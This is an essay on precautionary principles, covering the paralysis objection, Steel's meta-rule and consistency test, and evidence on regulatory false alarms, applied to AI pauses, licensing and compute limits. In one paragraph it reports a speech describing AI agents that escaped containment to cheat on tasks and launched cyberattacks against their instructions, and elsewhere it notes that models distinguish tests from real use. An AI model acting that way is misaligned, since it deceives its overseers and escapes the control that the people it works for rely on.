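# Proportionality and Consistency in Precautionary Principles, and What They Require of AI Pauses, Licensing and Scaling Limits

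## What is a precautionary principle, and why have philosophers rebuilt it?

A precautionary principle calls for, or permits, protective measures against a serious threat before science has established the threat. The idea entered public policy through environmental law. German governments built their environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, and the United Nations gave the idea what was apparently its first international recognition in the 1982 World Charter for Nature. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) reported variations on it in at least fourteen international documents. People have invoked it in debates about chemicals, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and the climate, and now do so in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the proposed precautions include pausing development,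 licensing developers and limiting the growth of models.

Part of the motive for precautionary principles is historical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal link, as with asbestos and lung disease, and by the time proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Few people object to learning from this history, but problems arise when someone tries to turn the lesson into a rule.

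### Rio and Wingspread

Almost every discussion of precautionary principles cites two texts. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro that June. Under this principle, a state facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

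The second text comes from 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which hosted the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They also agreed that the proponent of the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

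The two texts sound alike but differ a good deal in strength. The Rio wording removes one excuse. A government that leaves a threat alone because the remedy costs too much, or because the damage would be small and reversible, has done nothing contrary to Principle 15. It goes wrong only if it pleads missing proof. Under the Wingspread wording, someone has to act. Any threat of harm is enough, and cost does not come up. Sunstein finds this only mildly more aggressive than Rio. For him the bigger step is the reversed burden of proof, and how big depends on what exactly the proponent has to show. (Critics sometimes assume that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a misconception: the idea is proof up to some threshold.)

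Such wordings can be read as if-then rules with three blanks: how bad a possible outcome must be before a precaution is due (the harm condition), how good the evidence for that outcome must be (the knowledge condition), and what the precaution is. Filling the blanks differently gives very different principles. Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, sorted the possibilities into four types, which Sunstein reproduces. Under the weakest, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. The second requires a margin of safety, which keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. The fourth and strongest prohibits the activity unless its supporters can show the same.

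### The dilemma

Critics argue that weak versions of the principle are empty and strong versions are irrational. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014).

If the principle is only that uncertainty does not justify inaction, it seems too obvious to need stating. People buckle their seatbelts and buy smoke detectors without proof that they will have a crash or a fire. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism but does not think them useless, and some people do reject them. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that until we are sure global warming is really a problem, we should take no steps with economic costs. Well-organised private groups exploit that demand for certainty.

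In *Reply to Sandin* (2006), the bioethicist Søren Holm argues that even Principle 15 is incoherent, because nobody can know that a measure is cost-effective when the science is uncertain enough to bring the principle into play. This objection seems too broad. If two filters remove the same amount of arsenic from drinking water, an official can pick the cheaper one without knowing how many people low doses of arsenic kill. Holm's objection does apply when nobody knows whether the measure would work at all.

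Strong precaution, at the other end of the scale, is the view that any scientifically plausible and serious hazard requires protective measures, whatever they cost. Sunstein accepts some version of the objection that this would be too expensive, but his own objection is that strong precaution "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". If universal precaution would impoverish a country, then poverty is another danger, and the principle should require precautions against that too.

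The argument is that strong precaution rules out the same regulation it requires. It applies wherever there is a plausible possibility of serious harm, and regulation can create that possibility in two ways. It can take away benefits that would have saved lives. For example, requiring long tests of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. Regulation can also push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. A country that bans nuclear power may well burn more coal.

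The regulation of arsenic in drinking water is a small example of the problem. American officials proposed to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved an estimated five to 112 lives annually. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, after which people dug wells and drank worse water. Strong precaution would therefore require a regulator to adopt the tighter limit, because arsenic might kill people, and also to reject it, because the tighter limit might lead people to drink worse water.

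Sunstein uses psychology to explain why people find guidance in a principle that gives none. People mind losses more than they value gains of the same size, and many believe that nature is basically benign. They focus on whichever danger comes easily to mind, neglect its probability, and overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere. The principle seems to offer guidance when they consider only one hazard.

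Defenders reply that the paralysis argument attacks a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Randall, who argues that it rests on two hidden assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of action and inaction are typically about equal. The first point has some force, since most official wordings mention severe harm. But Holm quotes a 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea that requires governments to take preventive measures when they have reason to assume that a substance may "damage amenities". The second point looks mistaken, because a rule with a trigger can contradict itself if both action and inaction reach the trigger, even when their risks are unequal. Coal and nuclear power, for example, might both reach it even if one is far more dangerous than the other.

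### Two repairs that fall short

One common repair is to raise the threshold for applying the principle. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) suggests specifying how much scientific evidence must exist before precaution is due, or adding a *de minimis* rule, which lets decision-makers set aside risks below a certain minimum. This excludes the more far-fetched fears, but Steel argues that it does not resolve Sunstein's cases, because the side effects of a precaution may meet the same standard of evidence. Suppose the principle applies only where published research supports a risk of serious harm. Such research exists on both reactor accidents and coal smoke, so the principle still recommends both closing the reactors and keeping them open. A higher threshold would remove more of these conflicts but also exclude more real threats, and no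 threshold fixed in advance can guarantee that no conflicts remain.

The other repair limits the dangers considered when applying the principle. In *A Paradox Out of Context*, Sandin (2006) responds to an earlier article in which Holm and John Harris called the principle incoherent. He argues that people apply it in a context where one type of danger is salient. In his example, a doctor prescribes antibiotics to a patient before surgery as a precaution against infection. Heavy use of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria, but the doctor is not taking precautions against that danger, so no contradiction arises.

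Steel objects that nothing justifies ignoring plausible and serious harms of a proposed action when deciding whether to take it. Anyone setting rules for prescribing antibiotics, for example, should consider resistance. A worse problem for Sandin is that the repair adopts the narrow view that Sunstein had identified as the source of the illusion. Steel also considers a more charitable reading, in which the apparent contradiction comes from framing the decision in two ways, once for this patient and once for all similar patients. Any decision rule can give different answers under different framings, so this would not be a fault specific to precaution. But the critics claim that the principle contradicts itself within a single framing, so the charitable reading does not answer them.

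Holm also rejects the appeal to context, for another reason. He says that at every stage in the development of genetically modified plants, people had identified important risks in the next stage. A principle restricted to environmental dangers would therefore have stopped the work each time, including before the first plant was made. This is a fair worry about strictness, but a principle can be far too strict and still be coherent.

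### Steel's three parts

Steel's solution starts from proportionality, the idea that a response should match the threat, which lawyers already attach to the principle. In its usual vague form, this idea does not answer Sunstein, because it only reminds us that governments have milder options than bans, and those have side effects too. So Steel makes it precise and builds it into a principle with three parts. The first is his Meta-Precautionary Principle, or meta-rule, which says that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The second is the if-then rule with its blanks filled in, and Steel calls each way of filling them a version of the principle. One version would ban any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another would replace the activity with an alternative, if feasible, once there is some scientific evidence that it will lead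 to such harm. The third part is proportionality, which has two requirements. Internal consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

The meta-rule constrains the other parts of the principle. In Steel's example, an official could not use it alone to decide whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic. But it counts against any version that demands so much evidence that uncertainty would paralyse the decision, and it prevents officials from using the search for the cheapest precaution as a reason for continual delay. Proportionality then removes versions that would forbid the precautions they recommend, and only a version that passes both tests can support a policy.

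Steel also wants precaution to influence how scientists set standards of evidence. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel's approach as a whole counts the same harm two or three times. Scientists using precautionary standards are more likely to report that a modified crop may be harmful, regulators reading the report are instructed to apply a precautionary rule, and the rule they apply is tailored to the crop. The objection has some merit, but internal consistency partly offsets the problem, since a standard of evidence lenient enough to admit a speculative harm from the crop must also admit a speculative harm from banning it.

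Lawyers use "consistency" in a different sense. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the European Union should apply the principle. One of its conditions, as Sunstein summarises it, is that a measure be consistent with similar measures already taken, so that hazards alike in relevant respects receive comparable measures. A government can meet this requirement but fail to be internally consistent, or the reverse. If it bans one food additive and tolerates another just as dangerous, each decision may be free of internal contradiction, but the two hazards are treated unequally. If it bans every source of electricity that carries a serious risk, it treats the hazards alike but creates the dangers of a country without electricity, which the same rule would tell it to avoid.

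### Three measures for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it does its tasks well, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. People write these totals as powers of ten, so a hundred million billion billion operations is 10^26. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

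A pause is a temporary halt to the development of AI systems above some level of capability or training compute. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain systems. A scaling limit is a ceiling or condition on how far developers may enlarge or improve their models, measured in computing operations or capabilities. A pause is the closest of the three to prohibition on Stewart's scale, though it is temporary. Licensing can put the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Wingspread group wanted. A ceiling on training compute is similar to a margin of safety if regulators set it below the level where they expect danger.

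Pauses, licensing and scaling limits fill only the last of the three blanks, the precaution to be taken. Two people can want the same pause for different reasons, one because catastrophe is merely possible and the other because tests have found a dangerous capability. They are relying on different versions of the principle, and one version may pass Steel's tests while the other fails.

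## What does it mean that uncertainty must not cause inaction?

Steel's meta-rule is that officials should avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A decision rule is a procedure for turning the available information into a choice. The meta-rule can also limit which arguments people may use in reaching a decision, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls principles of this kind "argumentative".

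The encyclopedia reproduces an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that helps show how such a filter works. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Officials could add iron acetate to the water, but this would do some harm to land animals that drink it. Some scientists think the iron would save the lake, some think it will recover by itself, and some think it will die either way. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

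| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

If the loss of the lake is a serious threat, officials who refuse to decide until the scientists agree on a column break the meta-rule. Two well-known decision rules need no probabilities, so officials can apply them without waiting. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is leaving the lake alone (−12 is better than −17). Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in the same column and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. That option is adding iron, which falls short by at most 5, while doing nothing falls short by as much as 7.

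Both rules pass the filter, although they disagree. Maximin recommends doing nothing, but it still passes because its reason is that the iron could make the worst case worse, not that the science is incomplete.

### What the rule excludes

The meta-rule excludes any procedure that gives no answer until someone has quantified the costs and benefits. It also excludes calls for more research with no end date. It allows research, and even delay, if the delay has a limit.

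Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes the American swine flu scare of 1976 in detail. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January with a new strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Most of the government's vaccine advisers wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One adviser suggested producing the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer signal of a pandemic. The meta-rule would allow this, since work on the vaccine would go ahead and injections would start if a particular kind of evidence appeared. By some accounts, the head of the disease-control agency and a few colleagues discussed the idea during a break and dropped it because people could die before the vaccine reached them, an argument the meta-rule also allows.

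Taken literally, though, the meta-rule would exclude too much, because every knowledge condition makes some uncertainty a reason for inaction. One version of the principle that Steel favours, quoted in Boyer's (2019) *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, restricts an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to catastrophe. A regulator using this version would set aside a feared catastrophe if nobody knew enough to describe a mechanism for it. So the meta-rule is more sensibly read as excluding only standards of evidence so high that serious threats would usually meet them too late. How high is too high depends on the case, and Steel declines to set one standard for all of them. The philosopher Colin Klein, who applies Steel's idea to laws protecting animals that may be sentient, expects such laws to be less fine-grained than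 we would hope.

### Is the rule trivial?

Critics say that no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, so the meta-rule has nothing to forbid. Steel replies that the rule conflicts with methods people actually propose for managing risk. The philosopher Christian Munthe, who reviewed Steel's book at length in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015), thinks this reply succeeds.

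Steel's main example is cost-benefit analysis. Analysts list the possible outcomes of each policy, convert them to money by estimating what people would pay for them, multiply by the probabilities and add up the results. Steel objects to allowing a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. If nobody can estimate the benefits, this rule blocks the precaution. Governments rely on such tests. In 1981, for example, Ronald Reagan ordered American agencies to apply cost-benefit analysis to new regulations.

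But cost-benefit analysis does not have to stall when the numbers are poor. The proposed limit on arsenic, for example, would have cost about $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives, which is anywhere from under $2 million to $40 million per life. An agency that values a life at $6 million should adopt the limit if it expects to save more than about 33 people. It can decide on its best guess or give extra weight to the higher estimates of lives saved, and either way it is still doing cost-benefit analysis. It breaks the meta-rule only if it puts off the decision until someone narrows the range. Steel's reply therefore shows that the meta-rule forbids a way of using cost-benefit analysis, not the method itself.

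### What counts as uncertainty

Decision theorists usually speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Steel rejects a traditional view that precaution applies only to uncertainty in this sense. He defines a matter as scientifically uncertain, in a passage Boyer quotes, when nobody has a model whose predictions for that task are "empirically well confirmed". Scientific uncertainty comes in degrees, and a model can predict one thing well and another badly.

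On this definition, estimating a threat's probability does not remove the uncertainty. The Rasmussen report, a 1975 study of American reactors, estimated the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. Hansen and Tickner point out that these figures left out human error, among other things. An official using the traditional definition might have classed the danger as a risk and concluded that precaution did not apply. Under Steel's definition, it would still be uncertain, because the model behind the figures had no track record of predicting accidents.

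His definition also shows why waiting is a bad policy for rare catastrophes. To confirm a model of reactor accidents thoroughly, scientists would have to observe many reactor accidents.

### The historical argument

Steel defends the meta-rule on historical grounds. He argues that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems only after long and damaging delays, and have seldom rushed into unnecessary regulation that did serious harm. A rule that discourages delay would therefore move policy "toward greater balance".

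Much of the evidence for this view comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001. Its contributors wrote histories of individual hazards. *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, an article in the trade publication edie, reports that they all worked from the same four questions and had to judge decisions by the spirit of the times, without hindsight. The harms they described include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland.

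These histories show that delay can be disastrous, but they cannot establish that it is more common than overreaction. Every case in the volume was a false negative, meaning that nobody took preventive action despite early warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but found none of the examples suitable.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such examples more systematically. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, by national bodies and journals. Only four cases met their definition of a regulatory false positive, which required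 that a government had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose it.

| What the researchers concluded | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk was real (about a third of the cases) | Acid rain |
| The science was still unsettled (about a third) | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
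| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| It was a false alarm (four cases) | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases does not support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, so the count reflects the quality of the complaints more than how often regulators overreact. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as real. If regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and all turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33. Unsettled cases are rarely resolved as safe, because harmlessness is so hard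 to establish. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

Over-regulation can also be harmful when the risk is real. A government may respond with a measure that does far too much harm, and the study would still count the case as a real risk. Nuclear power is the most important example. Construction of new American plants stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the risk analyst John Graham argues that the country became deeply dependent on fossil fuels as a result. Hansen and Tickner reply that the plants were also expensive, that nobody had solved the problem of their waste, and that there was never an official moratorium. These are good reasons not to call the case a false alarm, but if Graham is even partly right, excessive caution did a great deal of harm that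 the study does not count.

Steel's argument about the size of the harms is stronger. The swine flu programme spent $135 million on vaccines and gave them to 40 million people. It also led to some deaths, and the pandemic never came. The other three false alarms did mainly economic harm. None of the four did nearly as much harm as asbestos.

Another difficulty is that uncertainty may not have caused most of the delays. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a passage from the 2001 preface that describes a lack of political will as apparently even more important in these histories than a lack of trusted information. If so, a rule about uncertainty addresses the lesser problem. It could still help, because people who oppose a measure for other reasons can use uncertainty to argue against it. Hansen and Tickner report that some industry groups have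 deliberately manufactured doubt about hazards. Under the meta-rule, such a group would have to argue openly that the measure costs too much.

### Objections to the argument

Munthe objects that Steel's theory "hangs in the air" because it has no ethical foundation. Calling a past delay an error assumes that the harm mattered more than the benefits of carrying on, and Steel avoids the ethical theory that would justify this assumption. Munthe also suspects that the argument is circular. It is uncertain whether a precautionary principle would have improved the record, so someone who adopts it anyway seems to assume that uncertainty is no reason for inaction, which the argument was meant to establish.

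A government can avoid the circularity by changing its procedures because the evidence on balance favours the change, which requires no special principle of precaution. The lack of a foundation is more serious, but how much it matters depends on the case. The delay over asbestos was wrong on almost any ethical theory, but there is much less agreement about how to weigh a chance of catastrophe from AI against large benefits to people alive now.

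The charge that Steel counts the same harm two or three times also matters for the historical argument. If past policy was unbalanced, the correction should be about as large as the imbalance. If scientists, the government and the regulator each halved the evidence they normally require, the final standard would be an eighth of the usual one, and nothing in the historical record supports a correction of that size. The meta-rule adds little to this problem, because it only rules out procedures that get stuck and does not give any harm more weight. The main danger is that scientists lower their standard of evidence and regulators, unaware of this, lower it again.

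Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new AI models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those developers had already applied a precautionary standard. A regulator could easily read "could not rule out" as "found", apply a precautionary rule of its own, and so count the same doubt twice.

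Boyer objects to the scope of Steel's argument, worrying that precaution would become overwhelming if that scope grew very wide. Steel's historical evidence concerns policies against catastrophes to human health and the environment that had a plausible mechanism, but Steel leaves the harm and knowledge conditions flexible, and also discusses the invasion of Iraq and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer thinks some extensions are reasonable. A driver who knows that he usually overestimates his skill has a similar reason to correct for it.

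### Does it carry over to AI?

Some AI risks are close to Steel's original cases, such as asbestos and overfishing. An engineered epidemic would be a catastrophe for human health, and there is a plausible mechanism by which an AI model could contribute to one. Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, has less in common with those cases.

The argument applies better to AI when we consider why governments delayed. The 2001 preface to *Late lessons* observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, whereas the costs of failing to act are more diffuse and come later. Steel likewise says that precaution typically applies where a short-term gain, often for an influential party, is weighed against a distant or uncertain harm. Bengio and colleagues find similar incentives in AI. Many of the harms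 fall on third parties, developers have information that outsiders lack, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. These incentives are a good reason to expect governments to act late.

The other half of the argument, that over-regulation seldom does serious harm, is much weaker for AI. The four false alarms concerned a sweetener, a method of treating food, a crop disease and a single vaccination programme. AI is a general-purpose technology, and restricting it could hold back medicine and science as well as software. Many of those losses would also be diffuse and in the future. For example, patients cannot lobby for an undiscovered drug because they do not know that they would have benefited from it.

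### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

The uncertainty is severe by Steel's definition. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability standards. Nobody can yet give such robust assurances about AI. But the uncertainty varies between risks. The evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities is robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities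 relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

The meta-rule excludes waiting for conclusive evidence as a response to the dilemma. It does not settle which early measures are worth taking. A government can comply by requiring developers to report incidents, or by setting a date on which it will decide with whatever evidence it has. The developers who added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 acted as the rule requires.

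The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, from July 2026, puts the problem less evenly, warning that governments may get clear evidence only when they can no longer use it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs this panel, so the two warnings are not fully independent. In a statement in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. That is a reason to reject complacency. The meta-rule stops uncertainty from counting against precaution, but it does not turn the lack of a guarantee into a reason for any particular restriction, and the case for precaution still has to come from evidence of a threat.

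Some of that evidence has arrived quickly. The Safety Report covers research from before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks contrary to their instructions. Bengio was arguing for action, and these incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control. Still, a government that had decided in February to wait for a warning would now have to say whether these incidents were the warning it was waiting for.

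A common argument against strict regulation is that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and nobody has a tested model, so the estimates are largely opinion. This premise is close to Steel's definition of uncertainty, and it is a good reason to keep such numbers out of a cost-benefit calculation that needs precise inputs. But it does not follow that governments should do nothing until the numbers improve, and waiting for that reason violates the meta-rule if the threat is serious and the evidence for it passes some reasonable standard. The argument also applies to low estimates, since a forecast of one in a million has no better record than a forecast of one in ten. Critics can still argue that the proposed mechanisms of catastrophe are implausible or that the restrictions would not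 work, because neither argument relies merely on the lack of a reliable number.

### Uncertain harms from restrictions

Restrictions on AI could also do serious harm, and that harm is uncertain too. The meta-rule applies to serious threats whatever their source, so uncertainty about the harm a restriction might do doesn't justify ignoring it.

Some defenders of precaution have tried to avoid this symmetry by arguing that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel rejects this argument because a government agency acts when it enacts a regulation, so the government causes any harm the regulation does. If anything, the distinction favours not regulating.

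In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form carcinogens in the body, but both banning nitrites and allowing them carried uncertain risks. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute had all their useful properties. American regulators decided against a ban, and in 1978 they required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which helps stop the carcinogens from forming. According to Hansen and Tickner, the industry eventually cut the nitrite left in cured meat to a fifth of its earlier level without weakening the protection against botulism.

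An industry's prediction that regulation will be ruinous should be judged on its evidence, as should a prediction of catastrophe, although history may justify some scepticism about the industry's claim. Suppose a supporter of a pause relies on a plausible mechanism by which advanced AI could escape control, without estimating its probability. The supporter then cannot dismiss a plausible mechanism by which a pause could hand the lead to less careful developers on the ground that nobody has estimated its probability.

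## How can a principle of precaution avoid forbidding its own remedies?

If officials must weigh the uncertain harms of a restriction as well as those of the threat, Sunstein's objection seems to return, because the principle will count against both acting and doing nothing. Sunstein adds, in *Precautions & nature*, that the principle forbids "every step in between". Steel's solution depends on this claim being false. Most threats allow many responses, some far milder than others, and he offers a procedure for finding one that the principle does not forbid.

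### Steel's procedure

A version of the principle is an if-then rule with three blanks: the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Steel would fill them in. With his efficiency requirement added, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a safety target, the level of protection that the policy should secure.
2. Define the harm condition as a failure to meet that target.
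3. Choose the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent recommendation.
4. Choose the least costly of the precautions that are internally consistent.

The difficult step is choosing the knowledge condition, which cannot be as lenient as possible. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* (Rechnitzer 2022) describes a hopeless version that prohibits any action if it is logically conceivable that the action could cause the slightest harm. Every action could conceivably cause some harm, and so could every prohibition, so nobody could use this version to justify anything. Steel's official therefore has to demand better evidence. But raising the standard of evidence also excludes some real threats, so the official stops raising it as soon as the version no longer forbids the precaution it recommends.

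Steel's procedure differs from the *de minimis* repair, which fixes a threshold in advance. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the principle all seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility of harm, not a far-fetched fantasy. A fixed threshold has to define "realistic" once for every case, whereas under Steel's procedure the standard depends on the remedy. Fairly weak evidence of the threat is enough if nobody can describe how the remedy would be disastrous, but a dangerous remedy requires better evidence of the threat.

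When officials compare costs, they should consider only precautions that would meet the safety target. Otherwise the comparison would favor cheap but inadequate measures, such as leaflets.

### The climate case

Climate change is a good test because critics use it to argue that the principle is incoherent. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* sets out the objection. If countries do not cut greenhouse gas emissions, climate change will probably contribute to a significant number of deaths by the end of the century. But cutting emissions might cause social and economic changes that leave many people worse off. Both are serious harms, so a principle that requires people to avoid serious harm whatever the consequences requires them both to cut emissions and not to cut them.

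Steel uses a version with a higher bar for harm. Under it, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. For burning fossil fuels, the mechanism is well understood, and Steel calls the possible effects catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. So this version requires some restriction on burning fossil fuels.

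Whether a restriction on fossil fuels could itself lead to a catastrophe depends on the restriction. Suppose governments banned all fossil fuels tomorrow. Farmers need them for fertiliser and machinery, and cities need them to bring in food, so there is a plausible mechanism by which the ban would starve many millions of people. The version of the principle that recommends restricting fossil fuels would therefore forbid an immediate, total ban.

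A carbon tax charges emitters for each tonne they release, and a government can raise it gradually. According to Neil Manson's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel puts the cost of an effective tax at 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050 and sees little basis for calling this an economic catastrophe. If the world economy grows by 2.5% a year, a loss of 3.5% would leave people in 2050 about as rich as they would otherwise have been a year and a half earlier. The tax might well reduce many people's well-being, as the critics say, but that is not enough to meet the harm condition, so the version recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

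The example also shows that Steel's principle can justify expensive policies, since 1% to 3.5% of today's output is between one and four trillion dollars a year. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids incoherence more cautiously. He would apply maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, only under restrictive conditions. As Steel summarizes them, the probabilities must be unknown, the precaution must be certain to prevent catastrophe at minimal cost, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe. Steel objects that many decision rules give the same answer in such easy cases, so these cases reveal little about what to do in harder ones. Gardiner thinks climate policy fits his rule, but to defend this he has to argue that people care relatively little about the output they would give up. Steel's version doesn't need that assumption, because it depends only on whether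 losing that output would be catastrophic.

The cost estimate still matters for efficiency. If a tax and a set of detailed regulations would cut emissions by the same amount, officials should choose the cheaper one. They should also subtract any side benefits from the cost. Burning less coal, for example, makes the air cleaner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Chisholm and Clarke's case for "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if they fail at their main purpose.

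Steel accuses people who analyse regulation's side effects of looking only for the bad ones. Manson replies that this criticises the analysts, not their method. In any case, Steel's own consistency test is similarly one-sided, because it counts catastrophes that a remedy might cause but not unrelated catastrophes that it might prevent. A carbon tax passes even without counting its side benefits, but a riskier remedy might fail even if it made the world safer overall.

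### When the remedy could also be catastrophic

The climate case is fairly easy because the tax is unlikely to cause a catastrophe of its own. In harder cases, both the threat and the remedy could be catastrophic, and the right choice depends on how good the evidence is for each danger.

The table below, which is an illustration and not part of Steel's account, uses three grades of evidence. *Speculation* means that someone can describe how the catastrophe might happen without contradicting established science. *Mechanism* means that scientists can explain in some detail how it would happen. *Precedent* means that it has happened before in similar circumstances. Each version of the principle covers any catastrophe whose evidence reaches at least the grade set for that version.

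| Evidence the version demands | Threat: mechanism. Side effect: speculation | Threat: mechanism. Side effect: mechanism | Threat: speculation. Side effect: mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | Requires and forbids the remedy | Requires and forbids the remedy | Requires and forbids the remedy |
| Mechanism | Requires the remedy | Requires and forbids the remedy | Forbids the remedy |
| Precedent | Neither | Neither | Neither |

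Raising the knowledge condition solves the problem when the evidence for the threat is better than the evidence for the side effect. An official who accepts mere speculation gets a contradiction, but requiring a mechanism lets the official set the speculative side effect aside and still act on the threat. The official applies the same standard to both dangers, whereas Sandin's appeal to context means looking at only one.

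When the evidence for a remedy's catastrophic side effect is at least as good as the evidence for the threat, any standard of evidence low enough to admit the threat also admits the side effect, and the principle forbids the remedy. So a potentially catastrophic remedy can pass only if the evidence for the threat is strictly better than the evidence for the catastrophe the remedy might cause.

The dispute about nuclear power and coal shows what to do when a remedy fails. There are precedents for both disastrous reactor accidents and mass deaths from coal smoke. If both count as catastrophes, no version of the principle can justify replacing reactors with coal. But officials could require stronger containment buildings, or close each reactor only when wind or solar power can replace it. Under Steel's procedure, they would look for a milder remedy like these, though one may not exist. If every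 available remedy fails, officials need some other rule to choose between them.

Steel formalises his if-then rules in an appendix, which according to Boyer includes an important uniqueness theorem about suitable versions of the principle. In the table, the procedure selects a single standard for a given remedy because the three grades form one ranking, so if any of them give a consistent recommendation, one of those must be the lowest. But this depends on being able to rank all the evidence. One threat might rest on a well-understood mechanism that has never operated outside a laboratory, and another on a repeated historical pattern that nobody can explain. Neither kind of evidence is clearly weaker, so two officials could follow the procedure correctly and end up with different versions of the principle.

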